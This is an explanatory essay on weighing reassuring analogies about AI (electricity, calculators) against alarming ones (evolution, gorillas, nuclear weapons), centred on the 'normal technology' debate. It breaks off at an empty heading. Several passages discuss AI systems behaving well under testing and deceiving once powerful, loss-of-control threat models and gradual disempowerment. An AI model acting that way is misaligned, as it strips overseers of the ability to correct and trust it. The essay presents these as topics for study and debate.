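# How to weigh reassuring analogies about AI against alarming ones

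## Two sets of analogies that point in opposite directions

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on analogies. Those who expect AI to be manageable compare it to electricity, pocket calculators, or earlier inventions that people feared without cause. Those who expect a catastrophe compare it to biological evolution, the arrival of a more capable species, or nuclear weapons. None of these analogies fits AI perfectly, but each side treats the agreement among its own as a reason for confidence.

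In October 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein put the dispute to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein said in his introduction that AI might be an "alien mind" or a new species, which would change society so completely that comparisons with past technologies no longer hold. Or it might be close enough to past technological revolutions that people already have a road map for it. Narayanan defends the second view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and objected to treating AI as something "akin to a separate species". The title of Klein's episode matches a point Narayanan had made on another podcast, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), that an AI system's power depends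 partly on the environment in which people deploy it, and that people control that environment.

The question in late 2026 was roughly whether AI belongs with electricity and the internet or is too new for them to be a guide to it. If AI is too new for those comparisons to be informative, then comparisons with evolution and atomic bombs may be uninformative too. Calling AI "a new species" also compares it with something already known.

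The word "normal" has itself caused confusion and disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they did not mean mundane or predictable. Watters (2026) still objected to the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given in November for a California State University series on AI in education.

Such analogies are older than today's AI systems. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects several that sceptics have used. One is that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The paper quotes a reply that people already spend huge resources on making AI more capable, so a closer match would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there. Another sceptic remarked that nobody rushed to write rules for aeroplanes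 before working out how to fly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI, unlike the aeroplane in that story, is already in use. The Mars exchange is typical of the whole debate in that the reply gives one real reason, about where resources are going, and then adds a rival analogy.

### How an argument from analogy works

An analogical argument runs from one thing to another: because the two are alike in some known respects, what is true of the first is probably true of the second. The known case is the source and the case in question is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form in three lines:

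1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

The source is typically the more familiar or concrete of the two. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example "an electric circuit is like a plumbing system", in which the plumbing system is the source.

A standard example comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited. Earth is the source and Mars, for instance, is the target. Both orbit the Sun, turn on an axis, have at least one moon, and are subject to gravity. Earth supports life, and Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets do too.

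In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse analysed such arguments by listing the features of the source and the target in two columns. The features they share make up the positive analogy, and the differences make up the negative analogy, terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) explain in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that a difference can take two forms: one thing may have a property that the other lacks, or both may have it in different ways. For Earth and Mars, the positive analogy includes their orbits, rotation, moons and gravity. The negative analogy includes the number of moons, since Mars has two and Earth has one, and the very thin air on Mars. There is also a neutral analogy, for features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. It included life on Mars in Reid's day, and for AI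 it now includes whether people will keep control of very capable systems.

A difference counts as a disanalogy here only if it bears on the conclusion. Mars's second moon has no obvious bearing on whether anything lives there, but its thin air plainly does. To tell which differences matter, we have to ask what produces the feature of interest in the source, in this case what makes life on Earth possible. Hesse called links of this kind within the source vertical relations, because they run down a single column of the table, while the similarities between source and target run across it. A long list of similarities can be worth very little without some idea of the vertical relations.

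A single disanalogy can make an otherwise attractive analogy fail. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin championed a theory that treated atoms as vortices in a fluid, like smoke rings. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that the crucial disanalogy was subatomic structure, because atoms have parts that the methods of vortex theory were useless for studying.

Analogical arguments vary widely in how much they can prove. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because similar equations govern both. Reid's argument is weak and shows, at most, that the possibility of life on other planets is worth considering. A case from pharmacology falls in between. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound whose chemical structure resembles morphine's, and noticed that it made the tails of mice curl into an S. Until then only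 morphine had been known to do that. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects too, but it took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people to prove it.

The word "plausible" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers use it for a degree of probability, so that each relevant similarity makes the conclusion somewhat more likely. Others mean only that an idea has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. Someone who says that AI is like a new species could mean either, and the first is a much stronger claim.

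### The members of each set

The reassuring analogies have all had prominent or recent users.

- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared a country that rejects AI to one that refused electricity a century ago, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'* (2026), a report from September. Altman concluded that countries have no real choice about adopting AI, and that it will set off an unprecedented boom in entrepreneurship.
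- Altman also supplies an example for calculators. In an interview in January 2023, when teachers were worrying about essays written by ChatGPT, Altman recalled that schools had adapted to calculators by changing what they tested in mathematics, and concluded that people would adapt to text generators as well.
- For past technology panics, there is Baule (2026), in *Beyond the Panic*, an October article for school leaders. Baule concluded that leaders who know the "historic rhythm of technology panics" can guide their institutions better as AI develops.
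- Narayanan and Kapoor, in April 2025, placed AI in the whole family of general-purpose technologies. They concluded that its large effects will take decades to arrive, and that people can and should keep control of it as they would of a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

The alarming analogies are just as varied.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced human beings who want many other things and invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that training an AI towards one aim is likely to produce a system that pursues different ones.
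- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared people to gorillas in *Human Compatible* (2019). The fate of gorillas now depends on what a more intelligent species chooses to do, and Russell concluded that humans could lose control of their own future in the same way.
- Nuclear weapons appear in the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published in May 2023. Its signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
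- Engineering in which failures cannot be repaired afterwards comes from Yudkowsky and Soares again. Their examples include space probes, which nobody can fetch back to the workshop after launch. They concluded that the builders of a superhuman AI would have to succeed at the first real attempt.

Some outcomes in the species comparison are much milder than extinction. The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* says that in the best case, AI keeps people like pets, in more comfort than they could have secured for themselves but no longer in charge. In the bad cases, AI exploits people like livestock, exterminates them like pests, or lets them go extinct through neglect. The essay also compares AI to a more advanced culture, like the Western empires that came to dominate other societies. In that comparison, people at best assimilate and share the gains, and at worst are enslaved or wiped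 out.

The same person can use both kinds of analogy. Altman has compared AI with electricity, but he also signed the 2023 statement, which put AI's risks beside those of nuclear war. A single analogy can also support different conclusions. When Altman's electricity comparison resurfaced in September 2026, the columnist Ridyard (2026) pointed out in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* that electricity comes with a great many regulations and safety protocols.

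### Why agreement looks like evidence

The three-line form of the argument has room for only one source. As the encyclopedia's article notes, lawyers constantly reason from several at once. Both sides of the AI dispute do the same, hoping that several weak comparisons will add up to a strong case. This is called triangulation, which means trusting a conclusion more because several lines of evidence with different faults agree on it.

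The word comes from surveying, and an example from navigation illustrates the condition. Suppose a navigator near a coast can see a lighthouse and a church tower. A compass bearing on the lighthouse places the ship somewhere along a line on the chart. A bearing on the tower gives another line, and the ship should be where the lines cross. Both bearings are rough. If their errors are unrelated, such as haze during one sighting and a lurch of the deck during the next, the navigator can repeat the sightings many times. The crossings will scatter around the ship's true position, and their average will get closer to it.

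Now suppose an iron toolbox beside the compass turns the needle by six degrees. Both bearings are then wrong by the same six degrees. With the lighthouse five miles due north and the tower five miles due east, the lines cross about three-quarters of a mile from the ship. They cross as neatly as they would in the right place, and repeating the readings a hundred times will not correct the error. The toolbox is a shared flaw, a single fault that makes every reading wrong in the same way.

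Both sides in the AI dispute can claim that several analogies with different flaws support their conclusion. A defender of the reassuring analogies can grant that electricity has no aims, that a calculator does one narrow job, and that a mistaken panic over some earlier invention is a fact about people more than about machines. The defender can then argue that, despite these different flaws, every comparison suggests that society adapts. A defender of the alarming analogies can grant that no engineer supervised evolution, that no gorilla designed a human being, and that a bomb makes no plans, and then argue in the same way for the opposite conclusion. Where the two conclusions conflict, at least one must be wrong. The source of the error is hard to find, because the person who picked the comparisons may have picked them because they agree.

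### Reference classes and the outside view

Another way to use the past is to count cases instead of matching features. Suppose a student has an essay due on Friday and plans to finish it by the Monday before. The plan looks sound because the reading is done and the weekend is free. But the student made a similar plan for each of the last dozen assignments and finished every one the day before it was due. Someone going by the plan would predict Monday, but Thursday is the safer prediction because it fits the student's record.

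Taking the outside view means predicting from the record of similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. Those past cases are the reference class, here the dozen assignments. The method works well for the student because nobody would dispute what belongs in the class. A year-long dissertation is harder to classify. If it counts as another piece of homework, the forecast is that it will be ready the day before it is due, but that forecast changes if it is grouped with other students' dissertations and many of those ran late. The student's record doesn't show which class is right.

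AI could belong to several reference classes, and The Roots of Progress describes four. As software, AI will have bugs, some of which will appear only after people rely on it. As a complex system, like a financial system, it may seem stable until it suddenly collapses. As an agent acting for someone, it may resemble an employee who chases a bonus at the employer's expense. The fourth class is an advanced culture or species. Someone who thinks of AI as software will expect a long run of faults and repairs, while someone who thinks of it as a species will doubt that anyone will be able to repair it. If each side can always answer the other's reference class with one of its own, the dispute may be nothing more than what critics call reference-class tennis.

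Every analogy in both sets is flawed, so choosing between the sets takes several steps. The first is to write out what each analogy concludes, because a comparison about the pace of adoption and one about the loss of control could both be sound. The second is to test each analogy for disanalogies, starting with the reassuring ones and holding the alarming ones to the same standard. We need those results to judge how much the agreement within each set is worth and to weigh the sets against each other. We then consider the suspicion that trading analogies is like playing tennis, which would make the weighing pointless if it were right. Finally, we look for evidence about AI itself, much as Schaumann ran tests on meperidine.

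## State what each analogy is meant to show

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, framed the dispute as whether artificial intelligence is normal. People who answer yes can mean quite different things. One may mean that AI will spread slowly, another that schools will cope with it, and a third that nobody will lose control of it.

The labels "reassuring" and "alarming" hide the same differences. They describe a comparison's tone, and several comparisons can share a tone without supporting the same claim about AI. The navigator's two bearings were useful because they came from the same ship. If one had come from a trawler and the other from a ferry ten miles away, the lines might still have crossed, but the crossing wouldn't have given either vessel's position. Before asking whether the analogies agree, we need to state exactly what each one is meant to show.

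### Four claims

Four claims cover most of what people want the reassuring analogies to show:

1. AI's effects on the economy as a whole will take decades to arrive.
2. People and institutions will adapt to AI, and the harm to human skills will be small.
3. Public alarm about a new technology is weak evidence that it will do real harm.
4. Humans will keep control of advanced AI.

These claims are very different in kind. Claim 1 is about pace, which economists can check over time. Claim 3 is about how much we should learn from people's fear, not about how AI behaves. If that fear is like a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast, it is poor evidence of danger, but the technology could still turn out to be deadly.

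Claim 4 needs the most care, because people can lose control in more than one way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge of it, from passive loss, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control even if no AI gains it. Claim 4 is false if any of these happens.

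The table sets both groups of analogies against the four claims. A dash means that the analogy has no direct bearing on the claim.

| Analogy | 1. Effects take decades | 2. People adapt | 3. Alarm is weak evidence | 4. Humans keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | for | – | – | – |
| Calculators | – | for | – | – |
| Past technology panics | – | – | for | – |
| AI as normal technology | for | for, in part | – | for |
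| Evolution | – | – | – | against |
| A more capable species | – | – | – | against |
| Nuclear weapons | – | – | – | against, indirectly |
| Engineering without repairs | – | – | – | against |

Electricity supports claim 1 because factories took decades to benefit from it. Altman used the same comparison to argue that no country can refuse AI, which is not one of the four claims, so you can't tell what someone is arguing just from their mention of electricity. Calculators support claim 2 because schools changed their tests and carried on. They have no bearing on claim 4 because they were never hard to control.

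The entry is "for, in part" because the normal-technology view requires so much adaptation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) predicted that future jobs would be radically different. Narayanan thinks people can manage the change, but doesn't think they can carry on as before.

The dash under claim 3 may be surprising, because Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami as a cognitive bias. By September 2025 they had decided that explanation was mostly wrong. People came to the early internet gradually, as prices fell and they tried it at work or at a friend's house. But new AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still think real adoption is slow, but they no longer dismiss the alarm.

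### How the normal-technology argument works

Only the normal-technology view includes an argument for claim 4. The view is also much more than an analogy. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor trace the path from a new AI method to its effects on society and look for limits on speed at each stage.

- **Invention** is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Hardware and cost can also hold methods back.
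- **Innovation** turns methods into products. A product has to be reliable as well as capable, and where errors are costly its makers can only gather experience slowly. The program AlphaZero took a few hours to master games by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because safety limited each round.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Even if the product is free and available at once, people need time to change their habits and learn its risks.
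- **Diffusion** is the wider process through which adoption grows. It can require new kinds of organisation, new social norms and new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor later gave the example of air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the costs of not modernising it are plain.

In slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches the stages to different kinds of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods. Studies of whether professionals work better with a product measure innovation, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators show whether society has adapted. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence only about methods, the first stage.

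Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument would apply even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit, because products, habits and institutions would still hold back the effects. In their later guide, they told readers not to move towards their view because a new model was disappointing, or away from it because of a breakthrough.

In the second part of the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They reject the single scale of intelligence on which writers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, often place animals, people and future machines. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools.

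Narayanan and Kapoor then describe a causal chain in which greater capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop more capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but they want to keep even very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

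The third part explains how they would do this. A company that uses an AI system to pay its bills can cap each payment, keep a log, block the system's access to payroll, and stop all transfers if the totals look odd. These measures limit the damage whether or not the system shares the company's aims. Narayanan and Kapoor draw such methods from cybersecurity and the engineering of other hazardous systems, and they expect firms to use them because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying.

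They also expect AI systems to earn trust in minor tasks before anyone gives them major ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before it runs anything important.

The obvious difficulty is that a system could behave well during tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem and think better AI will also help people detect it. Their opponents think a superintelligent system would evade detection. Much of the dispute over claim 4 is about whether people could detect such deception, and the history of electricity can't settle that.

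Claim 4 has limits even on Narayanan and Kapoor's own terms. They describe what they see as the median outcome, leave out military AI, and decline to predict what comes after the advanced AI discussed in their essay. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is zero.

### The economic half and the safety half

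In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor separated two sets of arguments. The economic case is that more capable AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety case is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They wrote that the two sets barely overlap, and that a reader could coherently accept one while rejecting or being unsure about the other. Many of the business AI strategists they had met especially liked the economic case because it matched their own experience.

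Narayanan's World Bank slides also treat timing and preparedness as separate questions. He answers "Over decades" to the question of how soon the transformative effects will come, and "We have work to do but we're on track" to the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks.

The two halves are not fully separate, because both rest on a few shared premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Someone who rejects that premise has less reason to accept either half. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* to reach a middle position may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

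That warning seems fair, but someone can still accept claim 1 and reject claim 4. They would have to explain how people would lose control while AI spreads slowly, not just average two forecasts.

The guide also corrects readers who took the essay as a sign that AI is overrated, a separate claim that Narayanan and Kapoor don't make. They deny being AI sceptics and point out that they compared AI to electricity in the essay's second sentence. Narayanan repeated the denial in Seoul, and said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones.

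### Where the alarming analogies meet the reassuring ones

The alarming analogies also lead to different conclusions. The evolution analogy concerns an AI system's aims, the gorilla analogy concerns its power, and the space probe analogy concerns whether anyone can repair a failure.

These look more like three steps in one argument than separate arguments for the same conclusion. An AI system with unwanted aims poses little threat if it is weak, and a powerful one is much less of a threat if people can correct it after it goes wrong. Together, the steps lead to the conclusion that claim 4 is false.

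The table has "indirectly" for nuclear weapons because the 2023 statement's call for priority is about the size of the danger and has little to do with how people would lose control. Other people compare AI to nuclear weapons to warn of an arms race, and Narayanan and Kapoor respond to that warning. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power, which set off no arms race and whose accidents do mostly local harm. Even if they are right, this does not answer the 2023 statement, because a danger can deserve priority without an arms race.

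None of the four alarming analogies bears directly on how fast offices adopt AI, whether pupils can still do arithmetic, or how often the public has panicked before. Someone could therefore accept all four along with claims 1, 2 and 3. The two sets of analogies conflict directly only on claim 4.

The people who use them do disagree about more than that. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by one of the *AI 2027* authors, disputes two separate theses, that AI will spread slowly and that it can be controlled without being aligned. But the two camps share part of claim 1. In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at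 least as well as the best humans.

They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect the other defences to help manage the effects of AI, while *AI 2027* predicts that these will fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman. The two camps therefore disagree about claim 4, even though they agreed on gradual diffusion before strong AGI.

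### Slow diffusion and a loss of control

A freight company might take thirty years to hand its work over to AI. In the first decade, the software plans routes. In the second, it sets prices and hires drivers, and in the third it advises the board, which finds that overruling it usually loses money. Every step is slow and follows a successful trial. By the end, the staff who could have run the company without the software have retired, and returning to human planners would drive customers to cheaper competitors.

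Claim 1 held throughout, but the board can no longer take back the decisions it handed over. If most firms, newspapers and government departments end up in the same position, claim 4 fails for society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces the human labour and thinking on which these systems depend. Voting and consumer choice could then lose much of their effect without any sudden takeover.

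Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be wary of giving up too much control, because letting AI carry out larger tasks from beginning to end makes the work harder to follow and the risks greater. That caution may well work as a check where the risks are visible. In the freight company, however, each transfer of control improved the results, so the board had no warning.

Control could fail quickly even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. A laboratory might build a very capable system while most offices are still learning to use an older one, and their slow adoption would not restrain the new system. AI could also transform the economy in five years and remain under firm control.

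### Slow adoption is not the same as safety

You can tell that someone has skipped stating the claims when they use evidence of slow adoption as evidence of safety. For example, a commentator might conclude from a survey showing that few firms have changed how they work that fears of an AI takeover are exaggerated. The survey supports claim 1, but it supports claim 4 only with a further argument about what keeps AI under control.

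The word "normal" makes it easy to miss the jump from slow diffusion to safety. O'Reilly, writing about Narayanan's views, calls diffusion the real bottleneck and then says Narayanan thinks fears of AI running amok are overblown "because AI is a normal technology". A reader could easily take slow diffusion as the reason those fears are overblown. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of jumping from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to "normal". That charge fits some summaries of their essay better than the essay itself, in which they argue for human control at length. People on the other side make a similar mistake if they treat a chatbot's rapid spread as proof that humans are losing control.

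A defender of the reassuring analogies can reply, with good reason, that slow change makes AI safer because it leaves time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis. Regulators and hospitals move slowly partly to catch such failures. When adoption is slow because people are being cautious, that is some evidence that they are in control.

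The alarmed side also wants more time. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported that the AI Futures Project was calling for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040 so that the world would be ready. Rodriguez and Cox explain that people would spend the extra years solving alignment, distributing the technology's power widely, and keeping the process reversible. The plan slows AI development but still involves economic growth "roughly doubling every year". That is close to the reverse of claim 1, which allows for fast development and slow economic effects.

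So the reply is only partly successful. The decades in claim 1 give firms and governments time to adjust to AI that is already in use. Someone could still build a dangerous system sooner, because the argument for slow effects holds even if research moves fast. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of development matters less. That answer depends on keeping power away from capable systems, which brings the argument back to claim 4.

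Time also helps only if people use it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that might correct them. For example, the freight company's drivers could strike, or legislators could require human managers. This is a gap in the gradual scenarios, but Jedlička does not conclude that society will stay in control. Resistance might reverse the trend or bring serious social conflict. The drivers and legislators would have had their best chance in the first decade, while the company still employed people who could run it without the software.

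## Test the reassuring analogies one by one

An analogy about AI can go wrong in two places. The story about the past may be false, or it may be true and have no bearing on AI. Three questions check for both:

1. Did the source case go as people tell it?
2. What caused the outcome?
3. Is that cause present in AI?

People who argue about these comparisons often skip the second question. For example, they list ways AI does or doesn't resemble electricity without explaining why electricity's benefits came slowly.

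### Bartha and Norton on good analogies

The three questions adapt an account by the philosopher Paul Bartha, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as two conditions. The first, which Bartha calls prior association, is a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the further feature we want to infer. The second, which he calls potential for generalisation, is that we have reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

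Geometry gives a simple example of how to test an analogy. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. With forty metres of fencing, for instance, a square plot encloses 100 square metres, while a plot fifteen metres by five encloses only 75. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha tests this guess by picking out the assumptions behind the proof about rectangles and checking whether any of them fails in three dimensions, rather than by counting the similarities between rectangles and boxes.

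Counting similarities can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was more likely to support life even though it was less like Antarctica.

In *Analogy*, Norton (2011) denies that any general rule lets us infer that things alike in some respects will be alike in others. Every analogy that fails is a counterexample to such a rule. In Galileo's study of the moon, one analogy succeeded and another failed. The moon had dark shapes that looked like the shadows of mountains, and depressions that looked like seas. The mountains were real, but the depressions held no water. The inference to mountains worked because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows the same way on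 the moon as on Earth. No similar fact connected depressions with water. Norton argues that each analogical inference needs a specific fact of this kind to justify it, and that scientists have to find out whether that fact holds.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, but objects that Norton's account fits only some analogies. Often the fact that would cover both cases is what people hope to establish. This is true of AI, since we wouldn't need to study electricity if we already knew that every general-purpose technology, including AI, takes decades to transform an economy. So it makes sense to use Bartha's conditions to find the important differences, and to follow Norton in asking what fact about AI would justify the conclusion. If an analogy passes, its conclusion deserves a proper investigation,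 which is all that Bartha expects an analogy to show.

### Electricity and the forty-year delay

People use electricity to support claim 1, that AI's effects on the economy as a whole will take decades. The historical evidence comes mainly from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. David was trying to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

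David's dates hold up well. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. By the end of the 1880s, electric motors still made up well under half of one per cent of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and it didn't pass half until the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged in that same decade, about forty years after the first stations. Devine (1983) similarly found that steam engines provided around 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century, and that electric motors provided about 78 per cent in 1929.

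These figures describe factories, but electricity changed other parts of life, such as city transport, much sooner. The first large electric street railway in the United States opened in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and by 1902 well over 90% of the country's street railway track was electric. David also notes that a new technology's early benefits often come as better goods and services, which productivity statistics tend to miss. The forty-year delay therefore applies only to measured factory productivity.

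The usual explanation for the delay is that factories had to be built differently before electricity could help them much. Tim Harford describes the old arrangement in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* One huge steam engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts and gears carried the power to every machine. The engine had to run even when only one machine was needed. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept this layout and saved little. Until about 1910, many factory owners considered electricity and still chose steam.

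The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor (unit drive). Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter buildings with more windows. Workers could set their own pace, so employers had to recruit, train and pay them differently. In the 1990 study, David found that the growth of these smaller motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

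But redesign was only one of the causes. According to David's later paper, the main technical parts of a universal electricity supply were in place only around 1902 or 1903. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8 per cent a year over the following decade, and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. So for roughly the first twenty of the forty years, factory owners were partly waiting for a complete and cheap electricity supply. Harford adds that new limits on immigration made American workers more expensive, which gave owners a reason to get more out of each one.

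Getting access to the technology should take less time with AI than it did in the factories, because people can reach AI systems through computers and networks they already have. The need for reorganisation looks much more similar. Harford cites research by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who found that many companies had gained little or nothing from investing in computers, while others had gained a great deal because they were willing to reorganise. So the pattern in the factories has appeared at least once more, with a technology much closer to AI.

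If an insurance office passes every claim across five desks and uses AI only to speed up the typing at each one, it is like the mill that bought one large motor. The bigger gain would come from letting one person, with AI's help, handle a claim from start to finish. A dynamo could not help plan such a change, but an AI system could draft the new procedure, write the software for it and train the staff. This difference weakens the case for a forty-year delay.

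AI would still have trouble with some of the work. Perhaps the third desk exists because of a fraud years ago that nobody wrote down. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. AI products may therefore have to improve through trial and error in each industry, and in each organisation for complex tasks. Privacy concerns also limit how much firms will share with AI companies. Even with a perfect plan for the insurance office, managers would still have to negotiate with the staff and satisfy the regulator.

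The more capable AI becomes, the more of the reorganisation it could do itself. Offices would also need to change less for a system that could do everything a remote employee does, because they are already set up for employees. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where work is physical, regulated or dependent on unwritten knowledge. It is weaker for a new company that builds its whole business around AI, because it has no old procedures to replace, much as a new factory had no shafts to tear out.

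David was also cautious about using the dynamo to make forecasts. Between 1899 and 1914, the share of American manufacturing power that came from the smaller motors grew by 26.2 per cent a year. Between 1979 and 1997, the corresponding measure for computers grew by 26.4 per cent. David warned that this close match was more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of identical causes. The path of a new technology depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make, so David thought that nobody could predict the future of computers from the history of electricity. The same must be true of AI. Electricity gives a good reason not to expect large economic effects as soon as a technology works, but the figure of forty years applies specifically to American factories.

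### Steamboats, mines and meatpacking

The electricity analogy has no bearing on whether people will keep control of AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor use other history for that question. One common fear is that companies will race to release AI systems they can't control, because a careful company would lose to a reckless one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are old and that regulators know how to end them. Their examples include the American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, where companies neglected safety because other people bore most of the cost, until regulation made the companies bear it.

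This story is broadly right, but a great deal of harm came first. A federal report in 1848 listed 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, which had killed more than 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, with boiler tests and licensed engineers. Even after that, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and more than a thousand people died.

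Mining followed a similar course. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 men and boys in December 1907. Congress set up the Bureau of Mines in 1910, but didn't give federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines until 1941. Reform came faster in meatpacking, at least for customers. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* appeared in 1906 and Congress passed a meat inspection law that summer, but the law did little for the injured workers Sinclair had set out to help.

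Narayanan and Kapoor give a more recent example, the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in one afternoon. Automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

In all these cases, regulation worked because the failures were visible and left most people able to respond. After an explosion, engineers could examine the boiler, newspapers could count the dead and voters could demand a law. If the law was too weak, people learned that from the next explosion. Many of AI's harms should follow this pattern. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses cancers, or a bank's system rejects good borrowers, people can find the fault and regulators can set a rule.

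This history is less helpful for assessing a loss of control over very capable AI. If the first serious failure left people unable to correct the next one, the process that made steamboats safer could not start. The history of steamboats doesn't show whether AI could fail in that way. The record of these industries supports a narrower conclusion, that governments can end a dangerous race between companies when they can see the damage and survive it.

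### Calculators in schools

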